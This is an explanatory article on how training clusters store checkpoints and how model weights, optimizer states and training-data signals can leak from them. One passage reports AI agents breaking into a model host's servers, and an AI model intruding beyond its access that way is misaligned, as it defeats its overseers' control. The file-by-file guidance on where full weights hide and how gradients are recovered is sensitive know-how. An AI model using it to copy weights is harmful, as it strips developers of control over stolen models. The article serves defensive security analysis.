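# How insecure training and fine-tuning infrastructure leaks model weights and optimizer states

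## How a training run stores a model, and who else can reach it

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT or Claude, consists mostly of numbers called weights. Together with the architecture, the fixed plan of calculations that uses them, the weights determine the model's output for a given input. Training adjusts the weights many thousands of times against a body of data. For the largest models this takes thousands of processors and several months, during which the training software repeatedly saves the unfinished model to storage. A person or program that copies the saved files may obtain the model itself, or much of the work that went into it.

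Model weights are worth stealing because training a model costs far more than running one. In its study of weight theft, RAND (2024), an American research institute, cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. RAND estimated that running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (fragments of words). Besides the weights, a thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, which RAND thinks an attacker might infer from the structure of the weights. These prices are old, but the argument depends only on the large gap between them.

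A developer also loses control over how a stolen copy is used. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that Anthropic, which makes Claude, could ban accounts that misused the model because Claude runs on a system the company oversees. Nobody can ban users from a model running on their own machines. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn in a joint paper, covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026), that organisations holding a model's weights can alter or remove its safety behaviour. Their warning concerns models whose developers published the weights on purpose, but it applies equally to leaked copies.

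### Why a run keeps saving

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the model processes a batch of examples, and the software measures the error and works out the gradient: for every weight, how much the error would change if that weight rose slightly. The simplest rule then moves each weight a little way against its gradient,

new weight = old weight − (learning rate × gradient),

so that a weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 2 and a learning rate of 0.01 becomes 0.48. The algorithm that applies such a rule is the optimizer. Large runs commonly use one called Adam, or its variant AdamW, which keeps a running average of each weight's gradient and another of the gradient's square, and uses both to set the size of the next move. These extra numbers are the optimizer state. A run that restarts without them takes badly scaled steps until the averages build up again.

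Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, with new data or for a new purpose. The existing model is called the base model, and its weights are often public. RAND sees no value in guarding particular copies of a public model. When a company fine-tunes one, the secret is how its own training changed the weights.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of a training run from which the run can resume. It holds more than the weights. *Goku* (Ge, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a video-generating model, lists the weights, a smoothed average of them, the optimizer states and the state of the random-number generators. Runs need checkpoints because large clusters fail often. *SCOUT* (Wang, 2026) cites a cluster of roughly 10,000 GPUs (the processors that do the training) with 100 to 230 critical failures a week, or one every 44 to 100 minutes. In another environment, a single job had up to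 two faults a day. When one process fails in a synchronised run, all the others stop, and the job has to restart from its last good checkpoint. If a job on 10,000 GPUs saves once an hour, a failure loses half an hour of work on average, or 5,000 GPU-hours.

Saving a checkpoint now delays training very little. Ge and colleagues report a delay of less than four seconds for a model with 8 billion weights, spread over thousands of GPUs. With delays this short, it makes sense to save often. A 90-day run that saves every half hour writes 4,320 checkpoints.

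Operators have good engineering reasons to store many old copies of the model instead of only the newest checkpoint. Faulty hardware sometimes returns a wrong number without reporting an error, and that number can corrupt the weights and then the next checkpoint. As Wang points out, restoring the newest checkpoint may then bring the damage back, so operators need an older, clean one. Researchers also go back to earlier checkpoints for debugging and comparison.

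### The path of one checkpoint

The weights and optimizer state of a large model do not fit in one processor's memory, so the training software splits them into shards and gives one to each process. To save a checkpoint, each process first copies its shard from GPU memory to the host machine's main memory, so that the GPU can keep computing while the shard is written to slower storage. In the tests of *DataStates-LLM* (2026), a system for saving checkpoints, the shards came to 10–15 GB per GPU, and each four-GPU machine set aside 80 GB of memory for them, about enough to hold its part of one checkpoint. The system then wrote the shards to Lustre, a shared file system that appears as an ordinary folder on each of the many machines that mount it.

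Other designs keep checkpoint data in additional places. *TierCheck* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) stores small differential checkpoints, which record changes since the last full save, in the machine's own memory and in a peer's, and sends full checkpoints to remote storage. If one machine fails, its peer still has the recent changes, but this also puts part of the model's state on a machine that did not compute it. Some set-ups also write to the machine's local disk, where a shard survives a crash and remains after the job ends unless someone deletes it.

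The shards are stored together on the shared file system. In an example from *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), every process writes its shard into one folder named after the training step, and each save takes up about 840 GB for a model with 70 billion weights. Anyone who can list the parent folder can tell from the folder names how far the run has got.

People who evaluate the model also need its weights. In the experiments of *LayerCheck* (2026), each checkpoint on the shared file system also contained a separate copy of the weights in a compact 16-bit format, for evaluation. This is convenient, but it puts the most directly usable form of the model beside the bulkier training files. An evaluation job may then load the copy on different machines, under a different account. The backup system copies all the files it can reach, and teams also send checkpoints to a bucket, a named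 container for files in cloud storage with its own access rules, to archive them or move them to another site.

Few runs would use every one of these stops, but one that did would leave the following behind from a single save.

| Place | What lies there | What normally removes it |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory | Live weights and optimizer state, in shards | The next training step |
| Host memory | Shards of the save | A later save |
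| A peer machine's memory | Recent changes | A later save |
| Local disk | Shards | A clean-up script, if one runs |
| Shared file system | The full checkpoint | A retention rule or a person |
| The same folder | 16-bit weights for evaluation | Deletion of the folder |
| Cloud bucket | The full checkpoint | An expiry rule, if someone set one |
| Evaluation job | A working copy of the 16-bit weights | Whoever ran the job |
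| Backup | Whatever the folder held at the time | The backup's own schedule |

Of these nine places, the three in memory clear automatically, but the other six can keep their files after the run ends. Different rules apply to those six, and different administrators often manage them. A team that keeps twenty checkpoints could have up to 120 sets of files to account for.

Protecting the main copy does not protect such extra copies, and RAND treats them as a separate route of attack. Its examples include training checkpoints left over after a run and a researcher's "temporary" copy, which can persist without anyone knowing they exist. RAND also cites a precedent from outside AI, in which Uber kept backups of databases with user data in a less secure environment away from its live service, and attackers found them there.

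### Who may be able to read a copy

Most of the people who could read a stored model are insiders, including the team's own colleagues. Cluster administrators often grant access by group, and a group may cover a whole research department when only five people work on the model. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, and RAND separates malicious insiders from those who make mistakes. For example, a colleague who copies a checkpoint into a home folder to test an idea means no harm but creates a new copy with new permissions.

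A tenant is a user, team or customer who shares machines or storage with others. On a university cluster, the other tenants are other laboratories, but in a rented data centre they may be competitors. Software configuration separates the tenants, and an error in it goes unnoticed until someone checks.

Some contractors and suppliers need accounts to maintain the storage, the network or the building. RAND recounts how attackers breached the American retailer Target by first getting into a heating and air-conditioning supplier, then using that firm's access to Target's network. Cloud companies and fine-tuning providers have more direct access to the model. A fine-tuning provider takes a customer's data, trains the model on its own machines and often stores and runs the result, so the customer depends on the provider's internal permissions, which the customer cannot inspect.

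An intruder with a stolen credential (a password, key or token that gives a person or program access) gets the same access to the storage system as the credential's rightful owner. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports on an experiment in which the security researcher HD Moore planted unique test keys in nearly two million requests to AI services. Intruders reused hundreds of the Amazon cloud keys, some within hours, and among other things checked whether they opened S3, Amazon's bucket storage. The experiment measures how quickly intruders try leaked keys, but not how often a real key would open a store of checkpoints.

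AI agents, which are models that can run code and use tools, are the newest addition to the list of those who can reach a stored model. An agent on a research cluster can open whatever its account can open. After OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI paused runs in its research clusters in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, according to its post *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then isolated workloads more strongly, removed potentially vulnerable shared services and cut back standing privileges, which are access rights that stay on even when nobody needs them. The post reports no case of an agent reading or copying weights, but it shows that a leading developer now treats its own models as possible intruders when designing its research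 clusters.

### Exposure, access and exfiltration

News reports use the word "leak" for exposure, access and exfiltration, which are very different events. Exposure means that someone without authority could have read a file, and the file's permissions are enough to prove it. Access means that someone without authority did read the file, and proving that requires a log of reads that was turned on beforehand and kept. Exfiltration means that a copy left the owner's control, and proving that requires network records or finding the copy elsewhere.

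The case of 302.ai, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, falls near the beginning of that scale. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* describes a publicly accessible storage bucket with 22.72 TB of data, mostly users' images, video and audio, along with more than 144,000 chat logs. Cybernews' researchers accessed the bucket but had no evidence that anyone malicious had done so. TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files* adds that they found the bucket in early August 2026 and saw it closed a month later, and that nobody outside the company knows how long it was open or whether others copied the files. The bucket held user data rather than weights, but a bucket of checkpoints with the same setting would leave the same questions unanswered.

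Later findings can also be more serious than the first ones. On 6 October 2026, Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and fine-tunes models for customers, discovered unauthorised use of an internal credential. Its first notice said that it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. According to *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026), the company confirmed on 10 November unauthorised access to some customers' secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights. The first notice may have been accurate when it went out, because the attackers got into development machines later, on 24 October. But a customer who read only that notice would have wrongly concluded that no customer's models or datasets had been accessed. The report does not establish that anyone copied the weights out of the company's systems.

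For someone outside the network, reading a checkpoint and taking it out are nearly the same step, because opening a file in a remote bucket sends its contents to that person's machine. The distinction matters most inside the cluster, where a colleague or an agent can read a checkpoint without it leaving the cluster. A finding of "no evidence of access" means very little if the storage system did not record reads.

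### Why training is harder to lock down than serving

Serving a finished model only requires text to go in and text to come out, and RAND suggests building the interface so that nothing else can pass. Fine-tuning needs a wider interface, because gradients and the model's internal results have to pass through as well. Debugging and research into a model's inner workings often use software with full access to the weights. Even a function that returns a single weight per request will return all of them if someone calls it often enough.

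Training code also changes more often than serving code. A serving system can run the same reviewed program for weeks, while researchers alter training code daily and bring in outside libraries, and each change runs with permission to read and write the model. Training files are larger because they include the optimizer state, so heavy traffic is normal and an extra copy stands out less. Every restart must give a new set of processes, perhaps on replacement machines, access to the latest checkpoint at any hour, without waiting for a person. Thousands of processors sit idle while engineers look for a fault, and Wang cites an average of more than half an hour to find a faulty machine by hand, and sometimes days. The pressure to restart quickly makes it tempting to grant broad permissions that work without further setup.

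OpenAI has struggled to combine tight security with fast research. According to Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure*, the company said in 2024 that it gave researchers only the access they needed, for a set time, while deliberately leaving them flexibility to iterate quickly. Two years later OpenAI wrote that meeting its new standards for research environments had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and many workloads for its coming model, Astra, remained paused until engineers could move them to the stricter set-up.

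A training cluster can in principle run without the internet, whereas a public service has to stay online and reachable, which limits how far anyone can isolate it. RAND's strictest recommendations accordingly include keeping weights on a fully isolated network except for production use. Isolation helps against outsiders but does little to reduce the number of insiders with access. RAND's experts disagreed about that number. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with authorised access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. RAND argues that narrower interfaces would ease this conflict, because many people could then work with a model without being able to copy it.

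## What a full checkpoint contains and what optimizer states add

The weights are the smaller part of a full checkpoint. SNIA (2026), a trade association for the data storage industry, describes the optimizer state as "often dominant". Some files in a checkpoint amount to a complete model under another name, and others have little value except to the team that saved them.

### The files in one checkpoint

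A checkpoint folder that a user uploaded to Hugging Face has a typical layout. The user trained with DeepSpeed, an open-source library that spreads training over many GPUs, and saved the run at step 40,000. These are the main files.

| File | Contents | Value to someone who copies it |
|---|---|---|
| `model_states.pt` | 16-bit weights, with their names and shapes | The model |
| `optim_states.pt`, one per process | High-precision weights and Adam's two running averages | The model again, and a trace of recent gradients |
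| `pytorch_model.bin` | Weights in a form that other software can load | The model, ready to run |
| `config.json` | The architecture | What a user needs to run the weights |
| `training_args.bin` | Settings such as batch size and learning rate | Most of the training recipe |
| `scheduler.pt` | Position in the planned rise and fall of the learning rate | Part of the recipe |
| `trainer_state.json` | Steps taken and logged measurements | How well the run was going |
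| `rng_state.pth`, one per process | State of the random-number generators | Little without the training data |

(The real names of the first two also include process numbers.) Besides the step count, a listing of the folder reveals the number of processes, because each has its own optimizer file. The large files also contain parts of the recipe. Lightning AI, which makes a training framework, has code for DeepSpeed checkpoints that looks for the number of steps taken and skipped, the learning-rate schedule, and the number of processes among which the run divided its data and its model.

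To resume a run, the software also needs the run's position in the training data, or it will repeat some texts and miss others. Some software calculates this position from the step count, and some saves the state of the data loader, which feeds examples to the GPUs. MinIO's *A Practitioner's Guide* describes a test in which IBM Research and the developers of PyTorch, the most common training framework, wrote a checkpoint of a model with 30 billion weights, including optimizer and data-loader state. With the data position and the random state, a team can replay a stretch of training exactly, which Ge and colleagues consider essential for debugging. The data position and random state are almost useless to an outsider who lacks the training data.

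### Fourteen bytes per weight

Large models usually train in mixed precision. The GPUs calculate with a 16-bit copy of the weights, at 2 bytes each, while the optimizer applies its updates to a 32-bit copy, at 4 bytes each. The 32-bit copy holds the master weights. Training needs it because single updates are tiny. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the next number above 1 is about 1.008, so a weight of 1 that should grow by 0.001 would round back to 1 at every step and never move. Adam's two running averages, which engineers call the first and second moments, normally take 4 bytes each. The total is

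2 (16-bit weights) + 4 (master weights) + 4 (first moment) + 4 (second moment) = 14 bytes per weight.

For a model with 70 billion weights, a full checkpoint contains 140 GB of 16-bit weights and three further sets of 280 GB each, or 980 GB in total. The 16-bit weights make up one seventh of the checkpoint and are all a thief needs to run the model.

Published sizes agree well with this sum. MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs benchmarks for AI hardware, lists a 70-billion-parameter checkpoint at 912 GB, which is 979 billion bytes if it uses binary gigabytes (1,024³ bytes each). It lists an 8-billion-parameter checkpoint at 105 GB, of which 90 GB is optimizer state. In binary gigabytes, that is about 12 of the 14 bytes per parameter, so MLCommons must be counting the master weights as optimizer state.

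Actual checkpoint sizes vary around this figure. Dell Technologies' *Storage performance* reports 100 GB for Llama 2 7B and 1.1 TB for Llama 2 70B, or about 14 and 16 bytes per weight, and the storage specialist Lockwood uses 16 as a rule of thumb. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives 840 GB for 70 billion weights, or 12 bytes per weight, which is the size of a checkpoint without a separate 16-bit copy of the weights. Ge and colleagues also save a smoothed average of the weights. This average adds 2 to 4 bytes per weight and is itself a complete model.

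Other optimizers shrink the part of the checkpoint that surrounds the weights.

| Optimizer state | Bytes per weight | Checkpoint for 70 billion weights | Share taken by 16-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam, 32-bit moments | 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 | 980 GB | 14% |
| Adam, 16-bit moments | 2 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 10 | 700 GB | 20% |
| Adam, 8-bit moments | 2 + 4 + 1 + 1 = 8 | 560 GB | 25% |
| Muon, one 32-bit moment | 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 | 700 GB | 20% |

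An 8-bit optimizer stores each moment in one byte, plus a scale factor for every block of weights. The scale factors take a little extra space. In tests by Zhang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Guarded Compression of Adam Optimizer State with Shared-Gradient Bounds*, ordinary 8-bit moments took 27% of the 32-bit size instead of the ideal 25%. Muon, a newer optimizer, keeps a running average of the gradient but not of its square. The actual size of its state depends on the run, because teams usually train some layers with another optimizer. DeepSpeed also has options, off by default, for keeping the master weights in 16 bits. All of these savings make a full checkpoint easier to copy, and it still contains the model weights.

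### Weights inside the optimizer files

With DeepSpeed, a team that protects only the file labelled "model" and treats the optimizer files as a by-product exposes the model, because the optimizer files also contain its weights. DeepSpeed's memory-saving method, ZeRO, divides the optimizer state among the processes, and DeepSpeed's *Model Checkpointing* states that each process has to save "its master weights and scheduler+optimizer states". The same documentation describes a routine that builds a complete 32-bit model from the checkpoint's optimizer states, and DeepSpeed places a script for this in the checkpoint folder. According to a comment in a copy of the script on Hugging Face, the script discards the two moments immediately because only the master weights matter.

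The routine lets researchers share or reuse a model without DeepSpeed. But if an administrator restricts the model file and leaves the optimizer files readable to a wider group, that group can obtain every weight the run has trained, at higher precision than the model file offers. If fine-tuning moved a weight from 1 to 1.002, a 16-bit copy in bfloat16 format would still store 1, and only the master copy in the optimizer files would record the change.

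Optimizer files alone lack some of the information needed to rebuild a model. DeepSpeed flattens the weights into long rows of numbers and stores their names and shapes in the model files, along with any weights the run left unchanged (frozen). Withholding this information protects little when the base model is public, because its architecture and original weights are public too.

Searching for a file that looks like a finished model can also miss a full set of weights. In ZeRO's third stage, the processes also divide the weights among themselves, and DeepSpeed doesn't gather them into one 16-bit file by default, so the folder may contain the whole model only in pieces. In DeepSpeed's "universal" format, each group of weights can have its master weights in `fp32.pt` and its moments in `exp_avg.pt` and `exp_avg_sq.pt`, all in the same folder. An access rule could separate these files by name,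 but a rule that covers the whole folder treats them alike.

PyTorch's distributed checkpoints split a save into files by process, so when a team saves the model and optimizer together, one file can hold pieces of both, with no label to separate them. The safest rule is to treat every large file from a training save as if it contains weights until somebody has checked.

A team can also leave the optimizer state out of its checkpoints with the `save_only_model` setting, which Hugging Face's *DeepSpeed ZeRO* describes. The software then can't reload the best checkpoint at the end of training, and it raises an error if a user enables both options. The setting suits a finished model better than the hourly saves of a run that may crash.

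### What Adam's averages record

The moments are the part of the optimizer state that is not simply another copy of the model. For one weight *w* with gradient *g* at step *t*, Adam with its usual constants computes

*m*ₜ = 0.9 *m*ₜ₋₁ + 0.1 *g*ₜ

*v*ₜ = 0.999 *v*ₜ₋₁ + 0.001 *g*ₜ²

*w*ₜ = *w*ₜ₋₁ − *η* × *M*ₜ / (√*V*ₜ + *ε*)

Here *m* is the first moment, *v* the second, *η* the learning rate, and *ε* a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Because both moments start at zero, they are too small at first, so Adam corrects them with *M*ₜ = *m*ₜ / (1 − 0.9ᵗ) and *V*ₜ = *v*ₜ / (1 − 0.999ᵗ).

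Someone who holds the states from two consecutive steps can rearrange the first equation:

*g*ₜ = (*m*ₜ − 0.9 *m*ₜ₋₁) / 0.1.

If a weight's first moment rose from 0.020 to 0.028, the gradient was (0.028 − 0.018) / 0.1 = 0.1. Repeating this calculation for every weight gives the complete gradient of that step, scaled down if the run limits gradient size, as many do.

A single full checkpoint is enough to recover the previous step's weights, because the third equation can be solved for them: *w*ₜ₋₁ = *w*ₜ + *η* × *M*ₜ / (√*V*ₜ + *ε*). The checkpoint contains every number on the right-hand side. AdamW also shrinks each weight by a known fraction, which is equally easy to undo. Going back another step fails because the first two equations have three unknowns, the two earlier moments and the gradient. Someone with the training data could compute the gradient and continue backwards until rounding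 errors spoiled the result. An attacker without the data gains very little, since the weights one step earlier are almost the same as the stolen ones.

Most saves are much further apart than one step. *CHECKMATE* (Bhardwaj, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Meta used a 30-minute interval in earlier work, and equates this to between 256 and 512 steps of training Llama 3 405B. The newest gradient makes up 10% of the first moment, the one before it 9%, the next 8.1%, and the last 22 together 90%. After 256 steps, the older first moment contributes only about two parts in a trillion to the newer one, so subtracting it reveals nothing more, and each save gives only a weighted average of recent gradients. The second moment decays more slowly, with 77% of the old value left after 256 steps. Two saves therefore give a weighted sum of the squared gradients between them, but not the gradients'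 signs.

Larger clusters save checkpoints more often. MLCommons estimates that a cluster of 100,000 accelerators (GPUs or similar chips) should save every 1.5 minutes. At the pace of the Llama 3 run, that would be every 13 to 26 steps, so the change from one save to the next would still be a blend of those steps' updates.

Bhardwaj and colleagues save the model state at every step. In their system, network switches send a copy of the gradients to separate "shadow" machines, which apply the same updates to their own copy of the model. They tested it with 12 training machines and 4 shadow machines. The shadow machines receive exact gradients, with no subtraction needed. Because each state and the next gradient fully determine the next state, the shadow machines can keep their copy current, and someone with one stolen checkpoint and a recording of all later gradients could compute every later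 version of the model.

Storing the moments in 8 bits makes a recovered gradient less accurate but does not hide it. In Zhang and colleagues' scheme, rounding can shift a first moment by up to 0.4% of the largest value in its block of 256. The formula for *g*ₜ can multiply that error by 19, to about 7.5% of the same value. Zhang and colleagues were concerned with whether training would resume correctly. With ordinary 8-bit storage, the next update changed by more than 1% of the learning rate for 2,469 of one million weights, and by 12.9% in the worst case. Their scheme stores the sensitive cases exactly and kept every first update after a restart within that 1% limit, so a compressed checkpoint can be nearly as good as a full one for resuming training.

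### How much training data could come back

Gradients matter for privacy because each one is computed from particular training examples. For instance, a single artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight and adds the results to a bias, another learned number. For one training example, the gradient of each weight equals that weight's input times an error signal, and the gradient of the bias equals the error signal. With inputs of 3 and 5 and an error signal of 0.2, the gradients are 0.6, 1.0 and 0.2. Dividing the first two by the third recovers the inputs exactly.

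Training usually averages gradients over a batch. Suppose the batch has a second example with inputs of 1 and 9 and an error signal of 0.4. The averaged gradients are 0.5, 2.3 and 0.3. Dividing the first two by the third, as before, gives about 1.7 and 7.7, which match neither example's inputs.

A real network has many neurons, so an attacker has far more equations to work with. Gradient inversion uses them by starting from random inputs, calculating the gradient they would produce, and adjusting the inputs until that gradient matches the stolen one. *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (Zhu, Liu and Han, 2019) tested this on image and language tasks, and recovered images accurate to the pixel and text that matched token by token. Of the defences that left the training settings unchanged, gradient pruning, which discards part of the gradient, worked best.

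These experiments concern gradients that machines exchange during training. By the formula above, two consecutive Adam states would give an attacker the same gradients. An ordinary saved state reveals much less because it blends gradients from about twenty batches, each calculated with slightly different weights. In large language-model runs, one batch can also contain millions of tokens. The 70 billion gradient values still far outnumber the tokens in a batch, so counting alone does not rule out an attack, but the search becomes vastly harder. Fine-tuning on private records with only a few examples per batch is more worrying. No published experiment appears to have reconstructed training data from stored moments, so the risk is inferred from algebra, and the success rate of such an attack has not been measured.

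The equations imply that a single optimizer state can leak a modest amount of information, namely which tokens appeared in the fine-tuning data. A language model has a table with one row of weights for each token it can read. In models that do not share this table with their output layer, only the rows for tokens in a batch receive gradients. If fine-tuning starts with fresh moments and a token never appears, its row's moments therefore stay at exactly zero. After a short run on medical records, for example, the saved state would show which word fragments occurred in them. If the base model is public, the fine-tuned weights reveal almost the same information, because the unused rows have either not changed or all shrunk by the same factor.

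In *Which Optimizer Leaks Most?*, Habani, Refael and Lindenbaum (2026) tested reconstruction from weights alone more directly. They trained small image classifiers with three optimizers and tried to recover the training images. Their attacker had the final weights and knew the architecture and optimizer, but had no optimizer state or intermediate checkpoint.

When training continues long after a network classifies all its examples correctly, plain gradient descent (SGD, the simplest update rule) gradually aligns the weights with a weighted sum of gradients from the hardest examples. The attacker exploits this by searching for images whose gradients would add up to such a sum. Muon and Adam lead to different conditions, so Habani and colleagues adapted the search to each. They scored the 30 best matches for structural similarity, where 1 means identical and anything above 0.4 counts as recognisable.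 The scores below are for 500 training images and no hints about what images look like.

| Task | Muon | SGD | Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd or even handwritten digits | 0.431 | 0.346 | 0.249 |
| Vehicles or animals | 0.551 | 0.229 | 0.138 |
| Ten kinds of object | 0.534 | 0.383 | 0.207 |

Muon's lead over SGD came partly from faster training, since SGD needed about a million steps to reach an error that Muon and Adam reached within 10,000. When Habani and colleagues trained all three to a similarly low error on 100 vehicle and animal images, and gave the attack the valid range of pixel values, SGD scored 0.623 and Muon 0.698. Adam stayed at 0.149. They suggest that Adam's condition leaves too few constraints to determine the images because it depends only on which weights are largest and on their signs. Their theory covers an idealised form of Adam, and they offer no formal privacy guarantee.

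The result is hard to apply to large language models. These networks had two hidden layers of 1,000 units and had trained on a few hundred images until almost no error remained, whereas a large language model sees much of its training text only once or a few times. Fine-tuning that repeats a small private dataset many times is closer to the experiment, although the network is still very different. Adam leaked least when the attacker had only the final weights, but a full checkpoint from an Adam run also includes two moments that this attacker never saw, so the result doesn't show that Adam is the safest choice for a training cluster.

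### What the optimizer state is worth to a thief

The clearest benefit of stealing the optimizer state is avoiding the badly scaled first steps of a fresh optimizer. On the first step of a fresh Adam run, the corrected moments are the gradient and its square, so the update becomes the gradient divided by its own size. Almost every weight moves by the full learning rate, whether its gradient was large or small. In a settled run, gradients of opposite sign partly cancel in the first moment, so most weights move less.

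A thief without the original moments can still resume the run. The usual remedy is warm-up, which starts with a low learning rate and raises it gradually. DeepSpeed has a setting that initialises the optimizer from 32-bit weights when the checkpoint has no optimizer state. A DeepSpeed code change listed by SemanticDiff, a code review tool, fixes a way of resuming training with a new optimizer that doesn't rely on the old one.

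Rebuilding the optimizer's moments takes little time compared with the full run. With the usual decay constant of 0.999, the second moment needs about 2,300 steps to gather 90% of its normal history. At the pace of the Llama 3 run, that is between 2.2 and 4.5 hours out of 54 days, or less than 0.4%. Many language-model runs use 0.95 instead, which cuts the rebuilding to 45 steps. Training also continues during this time, only less efficiently. This is an estimate from the equations, and a restart could set training back further if the model's error rose sharply, but the delay would have to be many times longer for the old moments to be very valuable to a thief.

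Few thieves would want to resume the original run, because only a well-funded rival would have the similar data and very large cluster it requires. Most others would run the model as it is or fine-tune it on their own data, and fine-tuning normally starts with a new optimizer.

The training recipe may be worth more to that rival than the moments. The optimizer files usually record the current learning rate and Adam's constants, and the smaller files add the batch size, the schedule and the logged error. A series of checkpoints also shows when the team changed its settings, which could save a competitor some expensive experiments. Most of the recipe is in the smaller files, which are tiny compared with a 980 GB checkpoint, so copying them would barely show up in network traffic.

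The size of a full checkpoint therefore protects the model less than it seems to. For a model with 70 billion weights trained with Adam, the moments take up 560 GB, but a thief who knows the format can skip them and copy only the 280 GB of master weights or the 140 GB of 16-bit weights. Once an old checkpoint is no longer needed for recovery, the owner loses little by deleting its moments, and doing so removes the one part whose privacy risk nobody has measured.

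## What can be done with partial weights, adapters and early checkpoints

A leak from one machine or local disk often contains only part of a model, and the size of that part depends on how the run divided the model among its processors. Whether the part is useful depends mostly on whether the rest of the model is public.

### How a run divides a model

In plain data parallelism, the GPUs train on different examples and average their gradients after every step. Each GPU holds the whole model, so one exposed GPU exposes everything. This suits only small models because everything must fit in each GPU's memory. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts the memory needed for a model with 70 billion weights at 1,120 GB per GPU, which is the 14 bytes per weight of a full checkpoint plus 2 for the gradient.

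Engineers have to divide larger models, and they can do so in several ways. Tensor parallelism splits individual matrices into strips, and *Distributed Cross-Channel Hierarchical Aggregation for Foundation Models* (2025) describes the processors in a tensor-parallel group as working on the same examples together. These processors exchange results at every layer, so engineers usually keep the group inside one machine, where connections are fast. Pipeline parallelism gives each processor or machine a run of consecutive layers, and each passes its results to the next. In full sharding, which DeepSpeed's ZeRO uses in its third stage, every processor stores an equal slice of the weights, gradients and optimizer state, and fetches the other slices when it needs them.

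Large runs combine these methods, and the number of processors is the product of the group sizes, as Together AI's *Data Parallelism* explains. For example, a run with 8-way tensor parallelism, 8 pipeline stages and 16 copies of the model uses 8 × 8 × 16 = 1,024 processors.

Suppose a smaller run has 64 processors, eight in each of eight machines. If the model is split into 64 equal shards, each processor holds 1/64 of it and each machine holds 12.5%. The other arrangements give very different results.

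| Arrangement | Share on one machine | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Plain data parallelism | 100% | Eight complete copies |
| Tensor parallelism inside each machine, with a copy on every machine | 100% | Strips that fit together |
| Pipeline parallelism, one stage per machine | About 12.5% | Whole consecutive layers |
| Full sharding across all 64 processors | 12.5% | A slice of every matrix |
| Hybrid sharding | 100% | Eight slices that fit together |

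For the 70-billion-weight model with a 980 GB checkpoint, 12.5% comes to 122.5 GB, including 17.5 GB of 16-bit weights.

Hybrid sharding divides the model inside a small group of GPUs and gives every group a full copy. Engineers choose it for speed because, according to *TorchTitan* (2024), the delay in exchanging shards grows in proportion to the number of GPUs, until adding more no longer helps. NVIDIA's *FSDP2 Parallel Plan* describes the common pattern as sharding inside a machine and copying across machines, and PyTorch builds its hybrid groups that way unless the user specifies others. Switching an eight-machine job to hybrid sharding therefore raises the share on each machine from one eighth of the model to all of it, without changing any file permissions. The full training state has to fit in one machine, which is easy for a model with 8 billion weights (112 GB) and hard for the largest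 ones. Fine-tuning jobs are often small enough to leave a complete copy on every machine.

The 12.5% figure for full sharding also covers only what a machine stores. *Sampling Parallelism for Fast and Efficient Bayesian Learning* (2026) explains that each GPU gathers the missing slices of a layer before computing it, then releases them. A snapshot of one machine's memory would therefore contain its own shards and perhaps a layer or two in full. But every weight in the model passes through every machine during a training step, so an intruder who can run programs on one machine for longer may be able to copy more than an eighth of the weights. The optimizer state remains on the machine that stores it, and in pipeline parallelism the weights normally do too.

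### A fraction of a model trained from scratch

If a company trained its model from scratch, a thief who has only some of the shards cannot get the rest from a public source. The closest evidence on how useful those shards are comes from pruning, in which researchers remove layers so that a model needs less compute to run, then train it briefly to repair the damage.

*Rethinking Layer Relevance in Large Language Models Beyond Cosine Similarity* (Hinostroza, Toro Icarte and colleagues, 2026) compares removing random layers with removing the layers whose removal did the least harm. Random removal is closer to a theft, because a thief rarely chooses which shards to get. The scores below were measured after the repair, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

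| Layers removed | Least harmful layers | Random layers |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60.5 | Competitive |
| 50% | 42.2 | 20.5 |
| 75% | 12.2 | 9.4 |

These scores are somewhat inflated because Hinostroza and colleagues chose the best round of repair training by its score on the test questions. Repair can also look more successful than it is. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* (2024), repair restored next-token prediction to near its original level, even at sizes where question-answering scores had collapsed before the repair.

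Some layers also matter far more than others. The open model OLMo lost an average of 66% of its accuracy across ten datasets when layer 16 was removed. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) found that removing certain single layers sharply reduced math and programming scores, and that the critical layers differed between models.

A thief with seven of the eight pipeline stages lacks 12.5% of the layers and might be able to repair the model enough to make it useful, if the missing stage held none of the critical layers. A thief with only one stage lacks 87.5% of the layers, which is worse than the harshest case in the table.

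The experiments are a poor guide to full sharding. A language model can survive the loss of a layer because each layer adds its output to its input instead of replacing it, but full sharding leaves no layer intact. *SS-HSDP* (2026) notes that FSDP2, PyTorch's current version of full sharding, splits each matrix along its first dimension by default. One machine in the example would therefore hold an eighth of each matrix, or 512 of the 4,096 rows in a typical one.

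Missing weights scattered through a model greatly reduce its performance if nobody restores them. Yu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models are Super Mario*, found that dropping a random 10% of a language model's weights could bring its performance close to zero. In *Partially Oblivious Neural Network Inference* (2022), hiding more than 20% of the weights of small image classifiers left an attacker with no significant advantage. But that attacker only filled the gaps with constants or random numbers, and a real thief could train the missing weights.

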